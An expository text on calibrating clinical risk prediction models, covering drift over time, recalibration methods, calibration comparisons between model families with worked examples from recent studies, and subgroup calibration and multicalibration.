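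van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors use it to choose treatment, its use has not changed any group's outcomes. A harmful model therefore cannot remain calibrated throughout unless someone refits it, and neither can a helpful one. The proof covers a simple case, with a single two-valued patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. To find out whether a model helps patients, they recommend a trial that randomly gives some clinicians access to it and compares patient outcomes.

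### Falling heart disease in Britain

Several of these causes may have contributed to the best-documented change in calibration over calendar time. *An assessment of the potential miscalibration of cardiovascular disease risk predictions* (Pate, van Staa and Emsley, 2020) used records of 3.9 million patients in England. A model fitted to patients who entered the study before 2010 substantially overestimated five-year risk in later entrants. Adding each patient's entry date to the model lowered the later entrants' predicted risks by 36% in women and 33% in men, and removed most of the miscalibration.

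Lowering the predicted risk by a third affects many treatment decisions. Guidelines recommend statins for people with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. A related analysis, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, found that accounting for the trend moved 62% of women and 51% of men at or above this threshold to below it. Across England, this could affect almost four million people.

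If statins had caused the decline, lowering the predictions would be a mistake, because patients would lose the treatment that was keeping their risk down. Pate and colleagues therefore re-estimated the trend as if nobody had started statins during follow-up. The reduction was still 33% in both sexes, so statins seem to explain little of it, assuming the records contain everything that influenced both prescribing and risk.

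Changes in how events are coded may explain more of the apparent miscalibration. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Using Framingham, ASSIGN and QRISK2* compares cardiovascular event rates in 2010 with those in 1998. The rate fell by 48% in general practice records but by only 6% in hospital records, so the apparent miscalibration depends on which records define the event. Changes in general practitioners' coding cannot explain the whole decline, though, because cardiovascular deaths on death certificates fell by 42%.

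The 2026 study that uses Jane as its example also measured how much its model's overestimation grew at later prediction dates. For five-year risks, the ICI rose from 0.001 one year after patients entered the study to 0.004 after five years, in both sexes. This average error is small partly because most patients were young and at low risk. For the tenth of women with the largest errors, the error was at least 1.1 percentage points by year five, up from 0.2.

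Discrimination fell more noticeably, from 0.863 to 0.838 in women and from 0.845 to 0.814 in men. The researchers attribute this to high-risk people having events and leaving the group. Each patient's later prediction also came at a later calendar date, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effects of longer follow-up and the national decline in heart disease.

In *Beyond P-Values*, Chakraborty (2026) proposes tracking ECE by calendar date and increasing human review when it passes a preset limit. In a simulated example, ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.12 while AUROC stays near 0.83. Such an alarm could detect drift like that in England, but it would also go off when doctors successfully treated the patients the model had flagged.

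### Three ways to recalibrate

**Intercept-only recalibration** changes every patient's odds by the same factor. The analyst calculates the factor from the calibration intercept in recent patients. In the last group of Polish intensive care patients, the intercept was −0.204. For a patient with a predicted risk of 60%, the correction has three steps:

1. Convert the risk to odds: 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.50.
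2. Multiply by e^(−0.204), or 0.815, which gives 1.22.
3. Convert back to a risk: 1.22 / 2.22 = 55%.

Recalibration changes a predicted risk of 10% to 8.3%. This method suits a general change in the event rate. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of coronary aneurysms in children with Kawasaki disease, uses it because 2.4% of patients had the outcome at one centre and 9.7% at the other.

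**Logistic recalibration**, or Platt scaling, fits a calibration intercept and slope together and uses them to adjust each prediction. The slope matters when a model errs in opposite directions at low and high risks. Swaminathan and colleagues cite two dementia models that still underestimated low risks and overestimated high ones after an intercept correction. The electrocardiogram model of Ozek and colleagues already had a slope of 1.06, so Platt scaling changed its predictions almost entirely through the intercept.

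**Isotonic recalibration** assumes only that the event rate never falls as predicted risk rises. The analyst sorts patients by predicted risk and starts with each patient's own outcome, 1 or 0. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, the analyst replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no such pairs remain. For six patients with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth are out of order, so the corrected risks are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1.

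With so few patients, the method assigns risks of 0% and 100% based on two people each. If the analyst uses the resulting groups as bins, ECE is exactly 0 in the same patients, so a meaningful test needs different patients. *CARDINAL Predicts Cardiovascular Risk From Non-contrast Cardiac CT* (2026) fitted and applied the correction on separate subsets of patients. ECE for ten-year risk fell from 0.117 to 0.058, and discrimination hardly changed.

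All three methods use only the old predicted risk. They cannot separate two patients who have the same prediction but different true risks, so they cannot repair the error for men with a recorded family history of prostate cancer.

### One correction or one for each visit

A single correction for all visits fails when the errors differ between visits. In the earlier example, the model predicted 20% for everyone, and the event rate was 30% at visit 1 and 10% at visit 4. A pooled intercept would be 0 and change nothing. Separate intercepts of 0.54 and −0.81 would correct both visits.

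Correcting each visit separately takes more data than fitting one correction to all visits. Suppose a model predicts a risk of about 10% for 1,000 patients at visit 1 and 200 at visit 4, and is well calibrated at both. An intercept fitted to all 1,200 predictions would usually move a 10% risk to between 8.4% and 11.8%. An intercept fitted only to the 200 at visit 4 could move it anywhere from 6.5% to 15%. A separate correction can therefore add more error than it removes.

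The slope is even harder to estimate. In the lung disease study, its 95% confidence interval was 0.94 to 1.04 with 10,907 patients but 0.70 to 1.35 with the 235 from the North East. A new model fitted to those 235 had an estimated slope of 0.29 in new patients, so its predictions would be far too extreme. Elayan and colleagues found that intercept-only recalibration generally gave more stable results than logistic recalibration.

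A reasonable compromise is to share one slope across visits and add a separate intercept only for visits that clearly differ and have enough events. Isotonic recalibration would need the most data, because it estimates a whole curve for each visit.

Recalibration also takes time because the analyst must wait for outcomes over the full prediction horizon. Elayan and colleagues reduced the delay by recalibrating the model to the most recent patients in the original development data, those diagnosed from 2010 to 2012. In patients diagnosed after 2012, the overestimate fell from 3.0 percentage points to less than one.

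### A correction that did not transfer

In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease in 400 patients from a hospital in Vellore, India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. The study fitted the recalibration methods on 60 patients and tested the models on 61 others. Four models did best with isotonic recalibration, and the fifth did best without recalibration. Their ECEs in the test patients ranged from 0.000 to 0.022, and all five had an AUROC of 1.00.

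The same models had ECEs of 0.68 to 0.76 in a second dataset, from a hospital in Boston. It had only 97 patients, 23 of whom (23.7%) had kidney disease. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing for every patient, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The Boston data are a public demonstration sample for software development, and the paper presents the comparison as a stress test, not a validation. The results do not estimate how such models would perform in a real clinic.

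The difference in prevalence cannot fully explain the high ECE, although Eniolade describes it as the most direct cause. Predicting the Indian prevalence of 62.5% for every Boston patient would give an ECE of only 0.39. All the calibration curves were below the diagonal, so the average predicted risk of kidney disease must have been between 92% and almost 100%.

Isotonic recalibration may have contributed. When a model separates the two outcomes perfectly, the method produces almost only risks of 0% and 100%. But it was not the only cause, because the uncorrected model had an ECE of 0.753 in Boston.

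These models had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.58 on the Boston patients, so they could barely rank those patients by risk, if at all. Recalibrating well on the same patients would give almost everyone a risk of about 24%, which would bring ECE close to 0 but leave the models useless.

### Whether to find the cause first

Swaminathan and colleagues object to "reflexive recalibration", which means adjusting a model as soon as it proves miscalibrated, without asking why. They imagine a cancer recurrence model developed at Hospital A that is miscalibrated at Hospital B because the two hospitals' pathologists grade tumours differently. If Hospital B's grading is unusual, a version recalibrated there will be worse for most other hospitals. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's grading, the recalibrated version will soon be wrong even at Hospital B.

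They also argue that knowing the cause helps other hospitals. Once researchers know that grading matters, any hospital can choose the right version by checking how it grades, without collecting data for a new correction. The treatment example gives a stronger reason for caution, because recalibration there would take effective treatment away from the patients who need it.

Doctors have to advise patients before anyone has settled why a model's predictions are off. *Causally Constrained and Uncertainty-Aware Cardiopulmonary Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the Pooled Cohort Equations, a widely used American heart-risk calculator, predicted 1.7 times as many events as occurred in a multi-ethnic cohort. Swaminathan and colleagues list lower intake of salt and trans fats as a possible reason for the overestimation in that cohort. Confirming this could take years, and meanwhile a patient whose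 risk is 7% might be told 12%. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Coronary Heart Disease Risk*, a review of models for people with type 2 diabetes, concludes that periodic updating and local recalibration should be the rule.

Searching for the cause can also fail. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* tried to check its predictions using only people who stayed on the same treatment, weighted to represent everyone. Even with data on four million people, a few patients received enormous weights, one above 2.7 million, and some estimated treatment effects were in the wrong direction. Swaminathan and colleagues accept that time and data are limited, and argue that even a partial explanation helps. They do not oppose recalibration once someone has looked into the cause.

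The two positions are compatible if the first correction is provisional. Before making it, an analyst can check whether the definition of the event or the recording of predictors has changed, and whether the overestimate begins at the treatment threshold. If neither is the case, an intercept correction is a reasonable temporary measure, and the analyst can use net benefit to assess whether it would improve decisions. If the overestimate does begin at the threshold, it is safer to keep the original predictions, tell doctors that they describe risk without the new treatment, and investigate further.

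## Comparing calibration between model families

Researchers can easily distort a comparison between two models without meaning to. If they recalibrate their new model but not the older one, the new model will probably have the lower ECE, and the recalibration may be the only reason. Any claim that one family of models, such as neural networks, is better calibrated than another therefore depends heavily on how the researchers ran the comparison.

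### What to keep the same

All the models should predict the same event over the same horizon, for the same patients at the same visits. If one model needs a complete set of blood tests and cannot give a risk for Maria's January visit, the analyst should leave that visit out for the other models too, because patients with missing tests may be healthier or sicker than the rest.

The models also need the same binning rule, but even then their ECEs are not fully comparable, because some models spread their predictions more widely than others. Suppose 15% of 1,000 patients have the event. One model predicts 15% for everyone. Another predicts 5% for 500 patients, 15% for 300 and 40% for 200. If both are perfectly calibrated, chance alone still produces an average ECE of 0.009 for the constant model and 0.014 for the more informative one. Simulating this chance ECE separately for each model shows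 how much of the difference between their ECEs it explains.

Either every model should be recalibrated with the same method on the same patients, or none should be. Reporting ECE both before and after recalibration is best. The first value measures the calibration error a hospital would see if it installed the model as delivered, and the second measures the error that a simple adjustment cannot fix.

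Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Researchers may try hundreds of settings for their own neural network and run logistic regression once with the defaults. The tuning metric also matters, since the settings with the highest AUROC may give a badly calibrated model.

### Testing the difference

When two models predict for the same patients, the analyst should estimate the difference between their ECEs directly, using a paired bootstrap. Each bootstrap sample is made by drawing patients at random with replacement and keeping all of each patient's visits. The analyst calculates both models' ECEs in each sample and takes the difference. The middle 95% of the differences from 1,000 samples is a 95% confidence interval for the difference in ECE.

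Testing both models on the same patients often removes a lot of noise. Suppose 1,000 patients all have a true risk of 15%, and one model predicts 10% while the other predicts 12%. By chance, the observed event rate may be 14% or 16%, but this changes the gap between predicted and observed risk by the same amount for both models, so the difference in ECE stays at 0.02. If each model were tested on its own 1,000 patients, the difference would vary with a standard deviation of 0.016, and the study could easily miss it.

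If the models err in opposite directions, chance variation in the observed rate raises one ECE and lowers the other. Suppose the true rate is 15%, and one model predicts 10% while the other predicts 20%. An observed rate of 16% gives the first model an ECE of 0.06 and the second 0.04, although they are equally miscalibrated. A paired interval for the difference reflects this extra uncertainty, but two separate intervals do not.

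The bootstrap still counts chance error twice in each ECE. If the two models' floors are similar, much of this excess cancels when one ECE is subtracted from the other. If the floors differ by about as much as the ECEs do, the difference in ECE is not good evidence that one model is better calibrated.

A small study will often produce an interval that includes zero even when two models differ in calibration, so such an interval does not show that they are equally well calibrated. To show equivalence, the analyst decides in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, such as 0.01, and checks that the whole interval lies between −0.01 and 0.01. An interval from −0.004 to 0.006 meets this criterion, but one from −0.014 to 0.006 is inconclusive because it extends below −0.01.

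ECEs from different datasets are not a reliable way to rank models, partly because small test samples inflate ECE. With ten bins and risks near 10%, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of 0.024 when tested on 1,000 patients. A model that is off by 1.5 percentage points for every patient averages about 0.015 when tested on 100,000, so ranking by ECE would put the worse model first. Differences in event rate, patient mix and binning distort the ranking further.

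### How each family gets risks wrong

Logistic regression tends to predict risks that are too extreme when it has many predictors and few events, because its coefficients partly fit noise. Penalised versions counteract this by shrinking the coefficients towards zero, but too strong a penalty pulls the predicted risks too close to the average.

A random forest gives a patient a risk near 0% or 100% only if almost all its trees agree. This pulls predictions towards the middle, although deep trees can still overfit. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. The predicted risks are too close to the average if training stops too early and too extreme if it continues for too long.

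Sequence models are usually neural networks that process a patient's history in order. They are flexible enough to predict risks near 0 or 1 for the patients in their training data, which makes their predicted risks for new patients too extreme. Developers also often give rare events extra weight in training, which inflates the predicted risks of those events.

Pretrained tabular models, also called tabular foundation models, are neural networks trained on millions of simulated tables. The user supplies the development data as a prompt, and the model returns risks for new patients without further fitting. Its calibration depends on how well its training on simulated tables carries over to the hospital's data, and on settings its developer chose.

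These tendencies do not always hold. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (Gupta, Delaney and Russo, 2026) compares several model families on records from a Boston hospital, apparently without recalibrating any of them. The paper's own model, tEHR, is a language model that reads the record as text. The transformer, a type of neural network that relates every item in a sequence to the others, reads the same events in coded form. CLMBR-T is a transformer pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients, and XGBoost is a boosted tree model. The table gives their calibration slopes, where a value below 1 means that the predicted risks are too extreme.

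| Outcome | XGBoost | Transformer | CLMBR-T | tEHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in intensive care | 1.12 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Return to intensive care | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.57 | 1.01 |
| Death in hospital | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 1.16 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.03 |

XGBoost's predictions were too moderate every time and CLMBR-T's were too extreme every time, but the plain transformer's calibration slope ranged from 0.66 (too extreme) to 1.25 (too moderate). Model family therefore does not reliably predict the direction of miscalibration.

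For return to hospital, tEHR had an ECE of 0.005 over 54,156 discharges, close to the 0.004 that a perfectly calibrated model would get by chance with ten equal-count bins. Gupta and colleagues do not give an ECE for CLMBR-T, but their other results imply an ideal ECE of at least 0.03, because about 31% of discharges had a predicted risk of at least 52.1% and only 41.6% of those led to a readmission. CLMBR-T's Brier score of 0.181 was worse than the 0.167 from predicting the average rate for everyone. XGBoost had a better Brier score of 0.142, although it ranked patients slightly less well than CLMBR-T (AUROC 0.742 against 0.762).

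CLMBR-T was also at a disadvantage, which may partly explain its poor calibration. It could use only 79.4% of the recorded events, because the rest had no equivalent in its vocabulary, and it could process only a much shorter history than the other models could.

### A simulation with known true risks

With real patients, researchers can only estimate calibration error from outcomes. Ebrahim avoided this by simulating patients whose true risks were known, and registered the analysis plan in October 2026 before starting the main run. The study compared three tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, with a reference model, FLIC. FLIC is a penalised logistic regression that performs well when events are few and whose average prediction matches the event rate in the development data.

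The 48 core scenarios combined three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%), four development samples (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients) and four relationships between predictors and risk. One relationship was a straight line on the logit scale, which logistic regression can represent exactly. The others included curves, interactions between predictors and a different link function. Ten further scenarios added difficulties such as 22 irrelevant predictors. In each scenario, the foundation models and FLIC ran on the same 150 or 200 simulated samples.

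The main measure was the true ICI, the average distance between each predicted risk and a smoothed curve of the true risks. The equivalence margin was 0.01, or 0.003 when 3% of patients had the event. The table counts the core scenarios by how each foundation model compared with FLIC.

| Model | Equivalent | Better | Worse | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | 44 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| TabICLv2 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
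| Mitra-v2 | 44 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All the "better" results came from samples of 200 patients with a 3% event rate, or about six events each. FLIC's predicted risks were far too extreme in these samples, with a median calibration slope of 0.53 in the straight-line scenario. All the "worse" results came from TabICLv2 with 3,000 patients and the same event rate.

A rating of "equivalent" is weak evidence that two models are equally well calibrated, because the equivalence margins are wide. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even the true risks were rated equivalent to FLIC rather than better. The calibration slopes show differences that these ratings miss. With 200 patients and a 10% event rate, FLIC's median slope was between 0.72 and 0.75, while TabICLv2's was between 0.83 and 0.85. Mitra-v2 and TabPFN-3.5 generally had slopes closer to 1, though TabPFN-3.5's predictions were sometimes too moderate.

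### Why 3,000 patients were not enough

Ebrahim also asked how many patients each model needed to be weakly calibrated in at least 80% of samples. At event rates of 3% and 10%, no model reached this threshold at any sample size. At a 30% event rate, a few models just reached it with 3,000 patients, but only one of them was a foundation model (TabPFN-3.5, in the scenario with curved effects).

Most of the failures came from the study's strict limits on the intercept and slope. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, the average error in predicted risk was only 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points for FLIC and about 0.7 for TabPFN-3.5. Errors of this size would seldom matter for a decision far from the treatment threshold.

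TabICLv2 did much worse, meeting the limits in only 8% to 13% of those samples. Most of the gap is likely due to its default softmax temperature of 0.9, which users can change. The model divides its scores by this number before converting them to probabilities, which makes the predicted risks more extreme. For example, a risk of 3% becomes about 2.1%. When Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1, the share of samples within the limits rose to between 62% and 71%, similar to the other models.

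### Recalibration with 100 or 500 patients

Ebrahim then recalibrated FLIC and the three foundation models on new patients from the same population. After logistic recalibration on 500 patients, TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 were equivalent to FLIC in all 58 scenarios, and Mitra-v2 was equivalent in all 57 it could run.

Equal recalibration thus removed the differences, but it did not always improve the models. It helped most where the original model was poor. In the straight-line scenario with 200 development patients and a 3% event rate, it lowered FLIC's true ICI from 0.019 to 0.008. For models developed on 3,000 patients, it made calibration worse, raising the true ICI by 0.004 to 0.011 for FLIC and two of the foundation models, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2. Those models had already learned from six times as many patients as the correction used, so the correction mainly added noise.

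With 100 patients for recalibration, every method worsened the calibration of models developed on 500 patients. In one scenario with a 10% event rate, where 100 patients would include about ten events, TabPFN-3.5's true ICI rose from 0.015 to 0.035. Isotonic recalibration was the worst method at both sizes. A study that recalibrates all its models on too few patients may therefore find no difference in calibration between them because recalibration has made them all similarly poor.

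### 1,000 random designs

The core scenarios all used eight predictors, and their results might depend on that choice, so Ebrahim drew 1,000 more designs at random, with 4 to 30 predictors, 150 to 4,000 patients and event rates from 2% to 40%. Ebrahim then fitted a statistical model to the results to estimate where each foundation model would do better or worse than FLIC.

The foundation models did better here, beating FLIC by more than 0.01 in 25% (TabICLv2) to 38% (Mitra-v2) of designs. Most of these designs had few patients and many predictors. None of the models was worse than FLIC by more than 0.01 in any design. Mitra-v2's figure covers only the 828 designs that fitted in the computer's memory.

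The estimates from the random designs matched the core results in only 12 to 15 of the 48 scenarios, but the plan required 40 matches for the core results to count as general. The estimates were too favourable to foundation models in small samples and too unfavourable at 3,000 patients. Part of the mismatch may come from the statistical model, since allowing the effect of sample size to vary with the number of predictors raised the number of matches to between 26 and 29. The evidence for near-equivalence is therefore strongest for models with about eight predictors and weaker for those with 20 or 30.

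Another part of the study used the real characteristics of injured patients but simulated their outcomes, adding a U-shaped effect and an interaction that FLIC could not represent. With 3,000 patients, FLIC's median slope was 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.98 to 0.99 in the core simulation. TabPFN-3.5's median slopes were between 0.97 and 1.08 across all three datasets built this way. When predictors interact or have curved effects, a logistic regression with only straight-line terms can remain overconfident even in a fairly large sample.

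### Laboratory histories in cancer

Sequence models should have an advantage when the order of a patient's measurements matters. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2.8 million laboratory results from 3,905 patients in Munich who had multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer. A transformer read each patient's results in sequence and predicted which complications would begin within two years. XGBoost and logistic regression received counts of each test's results in each value range, without their order or timing.

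The transformer ranked patients better for six of eight outcome groups and about equally well for the other two. Its largest gain in AUROC was 0.11, for myelodysplastic syndromes, a group of bone marrow disorders. But after Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and outcome group, all three models were similarly well calibrated, with calibration plots that overlapped closely and stayed near the diagonal.

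The comparison required recalibration because the raw group scores were not meant to be risks. Lübberstedt and colleagues scored each group of diagnoses by the highest probability assigned to any diagnosis in it. If a group contained two independent complications, each with a 10% risk, its score would be 10%, although the patient's chance of at least one is 19%. The transformer's training also gave extra weight to rare diagnoses.

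The test set was too small to rule out moderate differences in calibration. It had 1,579 sequences from 390 patients, or about 158 in each of ten bins. For cardiovascular disease, which followed 30% of the sequences, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about three percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Most patients contributed several sequences, which makes the chance error larger. Myelodysplastic syndromes had only 21 cases, so neither the gain in AUROC nor the calibration plot is reliable for that outcome.

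### Emergency admissions in English primary care

Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) studied far more patients in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*. They trained three models on 570,125 people aged 65 or over to predict an emergency hospital admission within a year, and tested them on 63,347 others. One model, LASSO, is a logistic regression whose penalty removes unhelpful predictors. Another, the temporal graph network, is a neural network that also uses the order of events and the time between them. The results are after Platt scaling.

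| Model | AUROC | Brier score | Calibration slope | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0.733 | 0.132 | 0.817 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.710 | 0.135 | 0.759 | 0.009 |
| Temporal graph network | 0.702 | 0.137 | 0.391 | 0.008 |

Aslam and colleagues recommend LASSO, partly because they consider it the only model with an acceptable slope. ECE ranks the models in the opposite order. However, the largest difference in ECE is half a percentage point, and the paper gives no interval for it.

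The network's slope and ECE are hard to reconcile. If a slope of 0.391 applied across the whole range of risks, a model with this AUROC would have an ECE of roughly 0.09, more than ten times the reported value. A small number of very extreme predictions could lower the slope without changing ECE much. The two figures may also come from different versions of the predictions, since the team tried Platt scaling on both the raw probabilities and their log-odds. Platt scaling fitted on log-odds in similar patients should bring every model's slope close to 1, but none of the three models has a slope that close.

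LASSO's good results come from its recalibrated version, although the paper also describes the model as ready for use without correction. All three models were trained with extra weight on the rarer outcome, and all three overestimated risk before recalibration.

Even the AUROCs are uncertain. In cross-validation on the training data, the random forest reached 0.734 and LASSO 0.705, almost the reverse of the test results. With so many patients, a change this large is very unlikely to be chance. The team weighted the two analyses differently, which may partly explain it. The study does support the narrower conclusion that a complicated sequence model brought no clear benefit over logistic regression in these sparse records.

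### TRACER and Dynamic-DeepHit

In *TRACER*, Ries and Seth (2025) compared two sequence models, so the comparison isolates design choices within a family. TRACER is a transformer that predicts when an event will happen, and Dynamic-DeepHit is an older recurrent network for the same purpose. They picked a random landmark time for each patient and gave the models the patient's history up to that point. They judged predictions by the integrated Brier score, which averages the Brier score over the prediction period, and by a concordance index, which measures ranking much as AUROC does.

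For sepsis in 70,372 intensive care patients, the results were as follows.

| Model | Concordance index | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.580 | 0.168 |
| Dynamic-DeepHit | 0.759 | 0.230 |
| TRACER | 0.816 | 0.111 |

Dynamic-DeepHit ranked patients much better than Cox regression but had a much worse Brier score. Better ranking normally lowers the Brier score, so Dynamic-DeepHit's predicted risks must have been badly calibrated. The calibration plots support this, showing that the model substantially overestimated some risks and underestimated others as the prediction period went on.

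Ries and Seth attribute the difference in calibration to how Dynamic-DeepHit learns. It fits one probability distribution over all future times and events at once, and part of its training rewards correct ranking, which can make the probabilities less accurate. TRACER instead estimates the risk in each interval for patients who have not yet had an event. Removing TRACER's main architectural feature raised its score only from 0.111 to 0.118, so the training objective is a more likely cause of the difference than the architecture.

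The paper does not describe recalibrating any of the models, so a simple correction might reduce or eliminate Dynamic-DeepHit's disadvantage. The evidence is also weaker in the smaller datasets. Among 312 patients with a chronic liver disease, TRACER scored 0.113 for death and Dynamic-DeepHit scored 0.199, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Breast cancer and rare events

*Independent evaluation of machine learning and deep learning models for breast cancer* (Nayak and Panicker, 2026) reports ECE for five kinds of model on three datasets. The Wisconsin data describe cells from breast lumps, of which 37.3% were malignant. The CSAW-CC data contain measurements from mammograms, and the SEER data come from an American cancer registry in which 15.2% of patients had died. All the ECEs use ten equal-width bins.

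| Model | Wisconsin | CSAW-CC | SEER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.010 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.047 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Random forest | 0.060 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.062 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Decision tree | 0.082 | 0.115 | 0.080 |

Logistic regression has the lowest ECE on every dataset, but often by a tiny margin. Its lead over gradient boosting amounts to fewer than two events among about 1,200 test patients on SEER, and between two and three events among 171 test cases on the Wisconsin data. Without a paired interval, neither difference is good evidence that logistic regression is better calibrated.

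The gap between these models and the two weakest is more convincing. On SEER, the decision tree was off by a total of about 97 events, compared with 12 for logistic regression. A single tree gives everyone in the same final branch the same risk, which is often 0% or 100% if the branch holds few patients. Naive Bayes treats related measurements as independent evidence. If tumour radius and tumour area both suggest cancer, it counts nearly the same information twice, and its predicted risk becomes too extreme.

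The decision tree also shows why the event rate matters. Its ECE is almost the same on the Wisconsin and SEER data, at 0.082 and 0.080, but this is about a fifth of the event rate in the Wisconsin data and more than half of it in SEER. For logistic regression, ECE is three times as high on the Wisconsin data as on SEER, but the ratios of ECE to event rate are close, at 0.09 and 0.07. The datasets also differ in size and in the outcome being predicted, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the event rate. Isolating it would require changing the event rate within one dataset.

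Some of the paper's other results need checking. Three of the five models have nearly identical accuracies on the Wisconsin and CSAW-CC data. One of those accuracies, 94.61%, is impossible on the stated Wisconsin test set of 114 cases, because 107 correct answers would give 93.86% and 108 would give 94.74%. The ECEs come from a separate split of the data, so this error may not affect them.

Nayak and Panicker tested five neural networks on three sets of medical images, and no network had the lowest ECE on all three. They used a shorter training schedule for the ECE analysis than for their main accuracy results, so a network's reported accuracy and ECE come from different fitted models.

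### Which differences remain

Most of the reported differences between model families are in the overall level of predicted risk or how widely the predictions spread, and logistic recalibration corrects both. The simulation provides the strongest evidence that families become similarly calibrated when all are recalibrated in the same way, and the overlapping plots in the cancer laboratory study also suggest this. CLMBR-T, which had poor slopes, and Dynamic-DeepHit, which had calibration errors, have not been compared with other families after equal recalibration.

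A larger development sample also narrows the gap. In Ebrahim's analysis of real stroke patients, TabPFN-3.5 had an ICI 0.024 lower than FLIC's for death within 14 days when both were developed on 200 patients. With 3,000 patients, the difference was 0.0005. Pretrained models may keep an advantage beyond that size when there are many predictors or their effects are complicated.

A change of population affects calibration much more than the choice of model family. One study used models developed on British stroke patients to predict death or dependency in other countries, where the event rate was 55% instead of 80%. Every model that the study recalibrated initially had an ICI of 0.20 to 0.22, and recalibration on 500 local patients lowered this to between 0.014 and 0.023.

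Logistic recalibration doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients, so differences in ranking between models remain. Once two models have been adequately recalibrated in the same way, discrimination and net benefit are usually better reasons to choose between them than a small difference in ECE. None of these studies reports ECE by both model family and visit, so a hospital that wants a model for repeated visits would still need to compare the candidates at each visit.

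## Patient groups and individual patients

A model with a low ECE can still be miscalibrated for a particular group of patients, because errors in different groups can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.20 for each of 1,000 patients, half in group A and half in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Predicted risk | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
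| Events | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Event rate | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Subgroup ECE is the ECE computed from one group's patients alone. In this example, it is 0.10 in both groups, although the overall ECE is 0. A better model that predicted 0.10 for group A and 0.30 for group B would also have an overall ECE of 0, so overall ECE can't show which model is better.

The error can harm one group even when the overall net benefit is positive. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of 15% or more, they treat all 1,000 patients. Net benefit is then 0.059 overall but −0.059 in group A, whose patients would be better off without treatment.

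### Small groups

Subgroup ECE is harder to estimate than overall ECE because each group has fewer patients. With ten equal-count bins and risks near 10%, a perfectly calibrated model's average ECE rises from 0.024 for 1,000 patients to about 0.07 for a group of 100. If an analyst reports the highest ECE among ten such groups, it will average about 0.10 even though the model is perfectly calibrated in every group.

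*ASD-Bench* (Singh, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) reports ECE by age group for 17 models that screen for autism using a ten-item questionnaire, each trained separately for each age group. A random forest with default settings had an ECE of 0.018 in children and 0.067 in adolescents. The test sets held about 503 children and 164 adolescents. With ten equal-count bins, perfectly calibrated models with the same Brier scores could have an average ECE of up to about 0.03 in children and 0.07 in adolescents, so chance may explain much of the difference.

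The adult test set was even smaller, at about 147 people, yet most models had a lower ECE in adults than in adolescents. The diagnostic labels came from the questionnaire itself, and many models could reproduce them perfectly in adults. These models predicted risks close to 0 or 1, where outcomes vary little by chance. AdaBoost also classified every adult correctly, but its ECE was 0.302, far more than chance could produce.

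For small patient groups, as for visits with few patients, the analyst can use fewer bins or report only the signed difference between the event rate and the mean predicted risk, with a confidence interval.

### Multicalibration

Checking calibration separately in a few broad groups can miss errors where those groups overlap. Suppose a model predicts 20% for everyone, and the event rate is 10% for younger women and older men but 30% for younger men and older women. If the four combinations of age and sex are equally common, the event rate is 20% among women, men, younger patients and older patients. Subgroup ECE is then 0 for both sexes and both age groups, but the prediction is off by ten percentage points in every combination.

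Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated, within a chosen tolerance, in every one of a large collection of groups that may overlap. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a measure of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). In their example, a lender assigns every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan. The predictions may be calibrated for the community as a whole, but they hurt the members who are likely to repay. Requiring accuracy for every conceivable group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, so multicalibration covers only sufficiently large groups that a simple rule can identify, such as a combination of four characteristics.

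Their algorithm corrects an existing model's predictions step by step. In outline, the analyst

1. divides the predictions into narrow bins,
2. compares the mean predicted risk with the event rate for each group's patients in each bin,
3. shifts those patients' predictions by the difference if it exceeds the tolerance, and
4. repeats the check until no large enough set of patients fails it.

The corrections must be repeated because a correction for women also changes the predictions for older patients who are women. The process still ends because, apart from small rounding effects, correcting a gap of size d for a share w of the patients lowers the Brier score in the development data by w × d², and the score cannot fall below 0. In the example with groups A and B, correcting group A lowers the Brier score from 0.160 to 0.155, and correcting group B lowers it to 0.150.

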